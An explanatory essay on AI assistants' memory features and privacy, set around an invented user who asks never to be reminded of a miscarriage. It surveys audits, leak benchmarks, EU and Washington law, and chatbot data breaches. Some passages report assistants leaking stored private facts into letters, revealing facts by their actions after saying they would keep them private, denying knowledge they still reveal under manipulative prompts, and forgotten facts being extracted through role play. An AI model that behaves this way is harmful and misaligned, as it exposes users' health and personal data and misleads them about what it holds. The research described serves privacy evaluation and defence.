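Claude's memories are even easier to export. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write out its memories of the user "verbatim", then saving the result on a computer as a backup or taking it to another service. If Joanne did this in April and in June deleted the entry about her miscarriage, the April file would still contain that entry.

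## What studies found in assistants' memories, and what assistants disclosed

The note about Joanne's miscarriage and the list she might export are invented. Real memory files are private, but some users have downloaded their ChatGPT data and donated it to researchers, who could read what ChatGPT had saved.

### Two audits of ChatGPT memories

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed data that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people request a copy of their personal data. Each user had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. The researchers searched for messages from the "bio" tool confirming a memory update, and traced each one to what the user had just typed. They found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

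To determine whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one, so they attribute the other 96% of entries to ChatGPT. The terms they list don't include "mention" or "bring up", so if Joanne had donated her data, her request would probably have counted as something ChatGPT saved without being asked.

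The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of them and special-category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, in 7%, or about 140 entries. Health was the most common type of special-category data, appearing in 61% of those entries. Of the people studied, 91% had personal data in their memories, 54% had at least one special-category entry and 35% had one about health. These percentages must refer to the 65 people with saved memories, because 91% of the original 80 would be 73 people, more than had any memories saved. That makes roughly 35 people with special-category data and 23 with health information.

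Two of the researchers checked the labels by independently labelling 100 English entries. Across both kinds of data, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. These agreement rates aren't very reassuring for a rare label. If 7% of entries are truly special-category, a labeller that never used the label would be right 93% of the time. The real share could be noticeably higher or lower. It is much safer to conclude that ChatGPT did save health information, even though OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to do so proactively.

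GPT-4o also classified 52% of entries as containing something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or preference. That group would include "Does not want it mentioned" along with any other preference, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people ask an assistant not to mention something.

Most entries matched what users had typed, but GPT-4o rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT made the harmless guess that the user likes Nirvana and saved it.

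A larger audit, Kiran Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (June 2026), covers 12,112 memories from 766 users, drawn from about 1,200 donated exports. GPT-5 labelled the memories. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. The highly sensitive category held 84 memories from 46 users, including 23 with medical details, such as drug doses or fertility treatment, and six about passwords, two of which contained the actual credentials. The category also covers trauma, addiction and domestic violence.

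Garimella had not expected to find so much about other people. The files of 205 users, more than a quarter, contained identifying information about someone else, such as a child's name and age or an ex-partner's behaviour. Only 0.6% of all entries showed any sign that the user had requested them. An abuser's name could therefore be in a user's memory before the user asks the assistant not to bring it up.

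| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| People with saved memories | 65 | 766 |
| Entries | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| Average entries per person | about 32 | about 16 |
| Sensitive category | Special-category data under the GDPR | "Highly sensitive" details, such as passwords, medical records and trauma |
| Share of entries in it | 7% | 0.7% |
| Share of people with at least one | 54% | 6% |
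| Entries with a detected request | 4% | 0.6% |
| Check on the labels | Two people labelled 100 entries | Spot checks |

The tenfold difference in sensitive entries probably comes mostly from the studies' different definitions. "User has asthma" is health data under the GDPR but hardly a medical record. Garimella also had GPT-5 look for special-category data but doesn't report a total, so the two studies can't be compared on the same measure. Dash and colleagues' participants also had about twice as many entries each, which gave each person more chances to have a sensitive one. Nearly all of those participants lived in Europe or the United States, while Garimella's sample includes users in India, Brazil and Pakistan.

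The figures for requests to save a memory also measure different things. A keyword search can miss requests worded differently and can wrongly count "help me save money". Garimella relied on GPT-5's labels and reports no comparison with human annotators.

Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that "may not be fully correct". It took a few hours and cost less than $10 in model fees. It is good evidence that such entries exist, since Garimella read some of them, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Neither sample represents ChatGPT users in general, because people with more to hide may be less willing to donate their chats. Both audits also examined the older list of saved memories, not the summary ChatGPT introduced in June 2026.

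Neither audit counted never-mention instructions, so the audits don't show how common the resulting records are. Some of the participants studied by Xu and colleagues had repeatedly deleted information or asked an assistant to forget it, and still didn't know whether it was gone. Their accounts show that people make such requests, but not how many do. A search of Garimella's 12,112 entries for phrases such as "does not want" would give a rough first estimate.

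### Facts that the visible memory leaves out

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured how much assistants recall beyond what their memory settings show. They invented two users with about 83 personal details each. In June and July 2026, they typed these details into free accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Google's Gemini and the companion app Replika, as part of ordinary requests for help. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory, and asked about each detail in turn.

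On average, asking these questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible memory did. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details in a visible memory, but still revealed some of them when asked. The answer could also depend on the wording. Copilot denied knowing one user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt. The gaps are rough because there were only two invented users, but Joanne can't trust a denial in a chat any more than a settings page that shows no stored details.

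The researchers then deleted the chats and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still revealed the detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 23.8% for Copilot, 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions, so some of what remained after two days might have disappeared later, but until then Joanne could still see the detail in ChatGPT's answers.

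Asking an assistant to forget something in plain language may work even less well. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems of the kind developers build into assistants, using 135 requests to forget. No system fully succeeded with more than 1.5% of them. Under the study's strict standard, a system had to have stored the fact in the first place, remove it, keep unrelated memories, still be able to learn similar facts later, and withstand attempts to extract the old fact through role play or guessing. Typically, a system either left the fact open to such extraction or deleted far more than the user had asked.

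Related clues are even harder to remove. In *MemCut*, a model chose ten messages to delete in addition to the one that disclosed the secret. A model reading what was left could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets, depending on the set-up.

### Stored facts in letters to employers and landlords

Suppose Joanne asks her assistant to write to her employer's human resources department about changing her hours. Her miscarriage might seem relevant to the model, but she would not want it in the letter. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested situations like this with ten fictional people, who had an average of 147 facts each in memory. For each task, such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease, the researchers put all the person's facts into the prompt, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories, and asked a model to write the message.

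The researchers first had GPT-5 decide which facts belonged in which message while playing three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. They kept a decision only when all three agreed. On average, a task needed about 7 facts and had about 84 that the message should leave out. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked what each message revealed, counting a fact only if the message stated it in full.

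The main score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across five drafts of every task. GPT-4o did best, at 14.8%. GPT-5 reached 25.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 44.4%, and the open model Qwen-3 32B reached 69.1%. A model gave the case number of the user's divorce in a message to a benefits coordinator in human resources, and mentioned a suspended nursing licence in a message to a landlord.

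These scores are cumulative, so they don't mean that a quarter or more of the facts leak in a typical letter. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in each draft, and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* drafts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 5% risk per draft becomes 23% after five drafts. GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, with one draft each. The cumulative figure matters more for Joanne, because her employer could learn the fact from a single letter.

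When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only what was strictly necessary, it revealed fewer private facts but also left out more of the facts the message needed. GPT-4o scored well, but it too left out necessary facts, including only 44% of them, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) does not rely on the test because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and a large share of its labels are missing. Some labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left out those on which the three personas disagreed. GPT-5 may have had an advantage in the test because the other models had to match its judgement of what was private.

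Later tests found similar problems in newer models and other settings. *PersistBench* tested whether memories from one part of a user's life intruded on answers about another. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, but the researchers had deliberately searched for cases that models get wrong, so ordinary use should produce fewer failures. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated office tasks and found that assistants wrongly disclosed sensitive information at rates from 15.8% to 50.9%.

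In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user preparing the description of a brunch event asked GPT-5.4 to summarise a to-do list. The model copied the whole list, including a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy.

Training can reduce such leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small open model to judge what is appropriate to share with each recipient and tested it on *CIMemories*. After 48 tasks, the model had wrongly revealed fewer than 5% of the facts, compared with about 26% before the training. This suggests that an assistant can have a memory without leaking at such high rates, although a result on one small model doesn't show how well the method would work in a commercial assistant.

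The case closest to Joanne's comes from Jarin and colleagues, who also tested whether Gemini would put stored facts into emails it sent by itself. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including an emergency operation after a miscarriage. The user had given none of them in the current conversation. The researchers used prompts meant to provoke such leaks, so the result shows only that Gemini could send this information to an outsider, and it might not do so in an ordinary email. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants didn't complete such tasks by themselves.

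These experiments concern facts that are private in some settings. They don't measure what happens when the memory also contains a request not to mention one of those facts, so Joanne's instruction might have kept her miscarriage out of the letter.

### Whether models obey an instruction not to mention something

Researchers could test never-mention instructions by giving an assistant Joanne's request, waiting a week, and counting how often the miscarriage comes up in chats about other things. None of these studies does that. The closest ones put the prohibition and the task in the same prompt, so they test whether the assistant follows the instruction but not whether it remembers it.

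Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,500 prompts that each called for one word. The instruction banned exactly that word, as in asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The result depended on *P₀*, the probability that the model would have answered with the word if it had been free to. Where *P₀* was below 0.2, the model used the banned word in 5% of its answers. Where it was at least 0.8, it did so in 44%. The fitted curve for the probability of a slip is

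*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P₀*)).

By analogy, the assistant should be fairly likely to honor Joanne's request when she asks for dinner ideas, and least likely to when she asks a question whose obvious answer is the miscarriage.

Prohibitions that named the banned word sometimes made it more likely to appear. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model then used it, compared with 13% of those where it didn't. In most failures, though, the prohibition didn't lower the probability enough. Rana didn't test a version that described the word without naming it, so the experiment can't show whether "avoid pregnancy topics" would work better than "don't mention my miscarriage". *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also examined this effect, but measured word probabilities rather than written replies.

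Models avoid the banned word much more reliably when it isn't the answer to the question. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, the concept appeared by name in 10% of the texts when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt prohibited it, whether by name or by description.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that larger models can still give away a forbidden subject without naming it. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. But when a second model was shown two stories and asked which was written with a given secret, it was right 64–79% of the time for five of the seven models, against 50% by chance. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

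Stricter wording didn't make the stories neutral. When Opus was told to avoid every association with "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at high speed. The instruction to keep the secret reduced the clues in most models' stories, but not in Opus's, which the second model identified 78% of the time with or without the instruction. Very short jokes did not reveal the secret, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was.

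Dinner ideas leave less room for such hints than a story does. But Joanne knows what the assistant is avoiding, so she might notice an allusion that a stranger would miss. A longer, more emphatic instruction may not protect her. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that one model leaked far more under a lengthy confidentiality policy than under a single line.

One user of an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, told Guo, He and Quan (2026) that it kept returning to a painful experience despite attempts to move on. For their paper, *Before Bringing It Up*, the researchers wrote a detailed prompt for deciding when to use a memory. One rule treats "do not mention it again" as also forbidding hints and questions on neighbouring topics. They compared this prompt with a brief one in 80 invented situations, using five recent models. Two other models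 judged the replies, and the detailed prompt did better overall, by 15 percentage points with one judge and 23 with the other. The benefit was clear for DeepSeek and Gemini but uncertain for GPT and Claude, and no human users rated the replies.

One reply to the brief prompt shows how an assistant can break such a request with a kind remark. When a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate, DeepSeek suggested putting aside "the sleeplessness, and those worries about 'possibly failing'", which reminded the user of both. Similarly, an assistant could remind Joanne of March by opening a dinner suggestion with a promise not to talk about it.

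An assistant may reveal a fact through its actions even if it avoids mentioning it. *AgentTell* (2026) tested assistants that browse websites for their users. In some sessions, the assistant wrote in its notes that it would keep a fact private, yet in more than half of those sessions it gave the fact away through its choices on the site. Claude, for example, noted that it would not share which subscription a user had, then opened the help guide for that subscription. If Joanne asked such an assistant to book a doctor's appointment, it could reveal her miscarriage to the clinic's website by the page it opened.

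## European court rulings on data that reveal health indirectly

Stored data, like an assistant's actions, can reveal a fact without stating it. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about health, sex life, religion and certain other subjects unless an exception applies. If Joanne lives in the EU, how the law treats her suppression record may depend on whether Article 9 also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact.

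"The user had a miscarriage and does not want it mentioned" is easy to classify as health data because it states health information outright. "No baby content, please" is harder to classify because it doesn't mention health, and Joanne might type it precisely to avoid writing the word "miscarriage". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means. Three of its judgments suggest that this instruction may also get the GDPR's stricter protection for health data, although none of them concerns an AI assistant.

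### From a partner's name to a pharmacy order

The CJEU's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Heads of organisations that received public money had to declare their private interests, and the country's Chief Ethics Commission published much of each declaration online. One head, called OT in the judgment, filed no declaration and argued that publishing one would be unlawful. The form asked for the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name isn't sensitive by itself.

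The Court held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing special-category data, although the wording of Article 9 gave it a reason to exclude such deductions. The article covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which seems to require a more direct link. The Court rejected that distinction because the GDPR's own definition of "data concerning health" uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would undermine the protection Article 9 is meant to provide.

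OT left room for doubt about private records, because the Lithuanian declarations were published online. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) removed most of that doubt. Meta recorded its Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, linked the visits to their accounts and used the data for purposes including personalised advertising. Germany's competition authority objected. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if such data allow someone to learn sensitive information, and that a visit can be enough even if the user types nothing. It left the German court to decide whether Meta's data allowed this.

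The Court added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. If a summary wrongly says that Joanne, rather than her sister, had a miscarriage, the note is still health data, even though the operator only wanted to give better replies. An accurate note about the sister would also count, because the prohibition covers information about people other than the user.

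The third case, Lindenapotheke, began when a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon and a competitor sued. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), customers entered their name, a delivery address and details of the medicine. Some of the medicines needed no prescription, and a customer could have been buying for somebody else. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024) that conclusions about a customer's health would be too hypothetical or imprecise for the order details to count as health data.

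The Court disagreed. In *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, the law firm Bird & Bird reads the ruling as confirming a broad interpretation of Article 9. An order links a person to a medicine and its uses, and it was enough that the customer would take the medicine "with a certain degree of probability". The Court also refused to treat some medicines as less revealing than others.

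### Applying the rulings to a vague request

On this reasoning, "No baby content, please" could well be health data. Several likely reasons for the request are medical, including a miscarriage, a stillbirth and fertility treatment. But some people who type it don't want children, or are tired of a colleague's baby photos. An order for a medicine points towards particular conditions because the medicine has a listed purpose, whereas anyone reading a request to avoid a subject has to guess the reason for it.

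The Court didn't say how low the probability can go. With no lower limit, Article 9 would cover a large part of an assistant's memory. A dislike of lentils could suggest a digestive complaint, and a request for flat walking routes could suggest a bad knee. Szpunar's narrower test would have avoided this problem but left many accurate guesses unprotected. The case concerned medicines, and treating every food preference as health data would go well beyond it.

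The other data stored with the request probably matter more than its wording. In the Meta case, the CJEU told the German court to consider what the data revealed "on their own or by linking them" with users' accounts. Joanne's account also contains her January question about prenatal vitamins and, unless she has deleted it, the March chat. An operator that holds all three would struggle to argue that her request reveals nothing about her health. The same words from a user with no such history might be an ordinary preference, and a filter that checks each note separately would miss the difference.

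The Meta judgment also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Chats fit that description fairly well, since people type recipe questions and personal secrets into the same box. Saved memories fit it less well, because the software writes them one by one and could leave out sensitive ones, as Claude does by default.

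### An abuser's name

Article 9's list includes neither a person's name nor the fact of having suffered abuse, so "Never bring up my abuser's name" is not clearly special-category data. But the user may reveal more by explaining whom they mean. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the user asks | What it reveals about the user | What it reveals about the other person |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't bring up Stan again" | That Stan is unwelcome | A first name, which rarely identifies anyone by itself |
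| "Never mention my ex-husband, Stan Hale" | Probably the user's sexual orientation, by the deduction in OT | His full name, a past marriage and probably his orientation |
| "Never mention Stan Hale, who beat me" | Possible injury or trauma | An alleged crime |
| "Never mention Stan Hale, his name gives me panic attacks" | Health information, stated outright | His full name and a strong hint that he did harm |

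The word "abuser" alone is only weak evidence about health, because abuse can be financial or verbal and doesn't always leave a diagnosable condition. Lindenapotheke makes it risky for an operator to rely on that weakness, since a reader could still think trauma probable.

For Stan, the more important provision is Article 10, which covers data relating to criminal convictions and offences. It allows processing only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A conviction for assault plainly falls within it, but it is less clear whether an accusation that never reached the police does. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the Court applied the same protection to reports of investigations and trials, whether or not the offence was proved, but those cases involved official proceedings. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 expressly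 includes alleged offences. A court might also find "abuser" too vague to count as data about an offence, because the word covers cruelty that isn't a crime.

Article 10 has no exception for consent. If it applies, the operator needs a law that permits storing the note, even if the user clearly asked for it. Claude's refusal to store criminal history would avoid this problem if it also covered accusations against other people, but Claude might then mention the name to the user in later conversations.

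If neither Article 9 nor Article 10 applies, the operator could rely on legitimate interests, one of the ordinary grounds in Article 6. The CJEU sets three conditions for this in the Meta judgment: someone must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the person concerned must not outweigh it. The user's wish not to hear the name should meet the first condition, and storing the name should meet the second because the assistant can't avoid a name it doesn't have. The balance probably favours the user as long as the operator uses the note for nothing else. The balance would be very different if the assistant repeated the accusation in a letter to a landlord.

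None of these rules would apply if a user wrote the same sentence in a private diary, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for those activities.

Stan also has rights under the GDPR. When a company gets personal data from somebody else, it normally has to tell the person concerned within a month. He can also ask for a copy of the data and any available information about their source, and can have false statements corrected. Applied literally, these rules could require an operator to tell an abuser that a victim had named him. But they have exceptions. The duty to notify doesn't apply where notification would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing, and the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. An operator should therefore be able to refuse to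 reveal a victim's note. However, someone falsely accused by a garbled summary would then have almost no way of finding out.

### Whether the instruction is explicit consent

Most of the exceptions in Article 9 don't fit Joanne's note. One covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the CJEU requires a clear choice to make the information accessible to the general public, and Joanne only typed hers in a private chat. Others cover medical care, legal claims and emergencies in which someone can't consent. A consumer assistant would realistically need explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a).

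A contract with Joanne would not be enough to justify storing the note, because Article 9 has no exception for contracts. The note might not satisfy Article 6 either, which allows processing that a contract requires. In the Meta case, the Court held that such processing must be "objectively indispensable" and doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service. Memory in general would probably fail that test, because an assistant can answer questions without it. The Court assesses separate services individually, however, and a note that carries out Joanne's own request is more likely to pass.

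Joanne's instruction has some features of explicit consent. She put it in writing, it concerns this exact subject, and she meant it to affect future conversations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, explains in its 2020 guidelines on consent that "explicit" refers to how a person expresses consent, for example in a written statement.

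Consent must also be specific and informed, though, and her sentence is about what the assistant says, not what the company stores. She may assume that the assistant will stay silent because the information won't be kept. Lindenapotheke counts against the operator here too. The pharmacy's customers typed in their details and wanted the seller to use them, since it couldn't deliver the medicine otherwise. The CJEU still required the seller to explain the processing and ask for explicit consent, so telling an assistant not to mention something probably isn't enough either.

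An operator could solve this by showing Joanne the proposed note and asking whether she agrees to have it stored for this purpose. Claude's sensitive-topics setting comes closer to this than a chat instruction does, because the user switches it on knowing that Claude will save such information. But the setting covers health, religion and politics together, so a court might find it too broad for someone who wants to store one request about one event. Asking about each note would be more specific, but Joanne might find it as unwelcome as Claude's notices.

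Consent is more complicated when the note concerns Joanne's sister, since Joanne can't consent on her behalf merely by mentioning her. Lindenapotheke doesn't resolve this. The Court recognised that an order might concern someone else's health, but the consent it required was the customer's.

The court also ruled in this case that EU countries may allow competitors to sue over GDPR violations under their laws on unfair commercial practices. In such a country, a rival AI company could challenge how an assistant stores health information without waiting for a regulator or a user like Joanne to act.

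### Erasure and marketing suppression lists

If Joanne withdraws her consent, the operator normally loses its legal ground for keeping the note, and Article 17 gives her the right to have it erased. The same right applies when a company no longer needs the data. The principle of data minimisation also supports erasure, because a company may hold only the data necessary for its purpose.

This is a problem for an assistant that responds to requests to forget by writing an exclusion note. "Forget about my miscarriage" sounds much more like a request for erasure, or a withdrawal of consent, than permission to store anything. If Claude's older design responded by storing "Exclude information about the user's miscarriage", it created new health data when asked to remove some. Anthropic could argue that the note did what Joanne wanted, but the company would still need an exception under Article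 9.

Marketing suppression lists involve a similar conflict, and the ICO, whose guidance applies the UK's version of the GDPR, accepts them as a compromise. The law gives people an absolute right to stop direct marketing, so a company has a good reason to keep whatever data it needs to comply. It uses the list for that purpose and not for marketing, so it can keep a person's entry after deleting the rest of their details.

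The comparison supports a never-mention feature in one respect, which is that an operator can respect someone's wishes by keeping a small record instead of deleting everything, provided it uses the record only for that purpose. But the two cases also differ in ways that weaken the assistant's position.

The GDPR gives nobody a general right not to hear about a subject, so an operator can't easily argue that the law requires it to keep Joanne's note. The closest provision is a right to have data restricted, under which a company keeps the data but mostly stops using them. This right doesn't cover Joanne's wish to avoid a reminder, because it applies only in certain situations, such as when a person disputes the accuracy of the data, or when the processing is unlawful and the person prefers restriction to erasure.

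A marketer also needs its list because outsiders keep selling it the same numbers, whereas an assistant's unwanted reminders come mostly from material in Joanne's own account. If the operator deletes the March chat, the saved memories and everything derived from them, there is little left for the note to suppress. Minimisation then favours deleting the note too, unless she wants the assistant to avoid the subject of miscarriage in general. If she keeps the chats, the operator has a stronger reason to keep the note.

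The note also has to do more than an entry on a marketing opt-out list. A company checks a phone number against the list before calling, without needing to know why the person objected. An assistant has to recognise when a conversation about work, food or a friend's baby shower touches on miscarriage.

The analogy works best when the marketing itself is sensitive. If a fertility clinic keeps a list of people who asked it to stop sending emails, each entry is only an address, but anyone who knows the list is the clinic's can guess why it had that person's details. On the reasoning in Lindenapotheke, the list could be health data, even though the ICO generally advises keeping one. The clinic would face much the same question as the assistant's operator, but it could point to the person's objection to marketing.

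### Removing the user's name

An operator might try to avoid these rules by replacing Joanne's name with a code. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, and *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) shows how far it helps. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

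The Court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell commenters about recipients when it collected their comments, because it could identify the commenters itself at that point. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

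For AI assistants, the ruling mainly helps outsiders who receive the data. The operator has to know which account a suppression record belongs to in order to obey it, so the record remains personal data for the operator. The GDPR might not apply to a research firm that received the instruction with a code and no access to accounts, as long as the firm couldn't identify Joanne in some other way. Free text often makes identification possible. "The user, a bookkeeper in Galway, had a miscarriage in March" could identify her to a colleague without a name, and "Never mention Stan Hale" identifies Stan even if the operator replaces the user's name with a code. The Court also treated an opinion as inherently linked to the person who holds it. The words "does not want it mentioned" similarly express something about Joanne as well as about an event.

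In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft would have narrowed Article 9 towards data that directly reveal sensitive facts, which would have undone much of OT. The Commission removed the change before publication. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, was "quite relieved" by the removal.

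The published proposal did include a change to the definition of personal data. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported the change on the grounds that it would write *EDPS v SRB* and an earlier judgment into law. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, argued that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Joanne's operator would gain little from the change, because the operator can connect the note to her account.

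The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and presented it as simplification (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition, adds standards for pseudonymisation and would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes for AI". That dispute is about training on conversations like Joanne's, but she is asking whether companies may store her instruction in order to follow it.

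None of this is law yet. The Council can't begin final negotiations until the European Parliament has a position. In early December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's internal talks had paused because of disagreements within the EPP, the largest party group.

### Washington State's different approach

If Joanne lived in Seattle, the closest equivalent to Article 9 would be Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023. It protects consumer health data, including reproductive health information, and covers many companies that US medical privacy rules do not. A company may collect or keep such data with the consumer's consent, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested.

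Article 9 has no equivalent to that second option. An operator in Washington could argue that Joanne had asked for lasting silence on the subject, which it couldn't promise without keeping a note. It would still have to show that the note contained no more than necessary, which would be difficult if "avoid pregnancy topics" worked just as well. Washington's exception applies only to data about the person who made the request, so it wouldn't cover a note about her sister's miscarriage.

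The Act also handles inference differently from EU law, where the Meta judgment makes the company's aim irrelevant. The Act expressly includes information that a company derives from non-health data, for instance by machine learning, and uses to associate a consumer with a health condition. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculates a "pregnancy prediction score" from a shopper's purchases. The purchases themselves don't count if the retailer draws no such conclusion. An operator that stored "No baby content, please" as a plain preference, without using it to infer anything about Joanne's health, might therefore fall outside the Act.

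Joanne's right to deletion is stronger in some respects. The company must also remove her health data from archives and backups within six months, and must pass her request on to the other companies it has shared the data with. She can also sue under the state's consumer protection law. The Act does less for the user who wants to avoid an abuser's name, because it has no counterpart to Article 10 and protects the note only if the note identifies something about the user's physical or mental health.

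## Leaks of chatbot data and what a stolen suppression record would add

The GDPR and Washington's Act limit what an operator may store about Joanne, but they don't stop an engineer from leaving a database open or a stranger from reading it. Both have happened to chatbot companies since the start of 2025, and in one small case the thief also got an assistant's memory.

### How chat data got out

In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security firm, examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become popular. Within minutes it found a database that anyone on the internet could search without a password. One table held over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's own services. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The logs covered only a few weeks, starting on 6 January, but it is not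 known how long the database was open or how many people were affected.

A few weeks of logs could expose something Joanne typed months earlier, because an assistant with memory adds her note to each new chat. If its operator logs everything the model receives, "The user had a miscarriage and does not want it mentioned" is logged again even when she only asks about dinner. Someone who obtained only September's logs could then learn of the miscarriage she mentioned in March. This is an inference from how such notes work, since Wiz reported chats and keys in DeepSeek's logs, not memories.

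ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches in the summer of 2025 because users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, not because of a security fault. Google indexed more than 4,500, according to Fortune (2025), although a disclaimer had warned that this could happen. The chats didn't identify users directly, but an earlier Fortune (2025) report noted that several contained details that could help identify them. OpenAI removed the feature, calling it a "short-lived experiment" that had made accidental sharing too easy, in a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*. Shared chats with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also appeared in Google's results in August 2025. In July 2026, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that apps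 and tools people had made with Claude were appearing there too.

A shared conversation shows the messages but not the notes that the software supplied to the model. Joanne's suppression record would therefore appear only if the assistant revealed it in a reply, for instance by promising not to mention her miscarriage.

Codeway's phone app Chat & Ask AI exposed the chats of far more people. The app passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but stores the chat histories itself. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher known as Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Harry extracted a sample of a million messages to check. The files held each user's complete chat history, the name they had given the chatbot and their settings for the model. If those settings included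 standing rules, one could have been "don't bring up pregnancy".

Codeway fixed the fault in all its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), but did not answer a request for comment from Fox News. How long the data had been accessible is not publicly known. The fault was a common mistake in setting up Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. Harry's wider scan of 200 iPhone apps found it in 103 of them.

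In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) described another exposure, an open storage area at the AI service 302.ai with 17.6 million files and more than 144,000 chat logs that contained personal information. The news site Cybernews found the storage area, and nobody has confirmed that a criminal also found it.

The case that did include an assistant's memory had one known victim. In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied files belonging to OpenClaw, an AI assistant, from a user's computer. The files included the assistant's memory files and "soul.md", which sets out how it should behave and what its limits are. Hudson Rock thought the memory files probably contained daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar events. It also thought the malware had been searching for ordinary secrets and had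 copied the assistant's files by accident, according to The Hacker News (2026). It expected criminals to start targeting such files deliberately. A never-mention instruction could plausibly be in either kind of file, since it is both a memory and a limit on behaviour.

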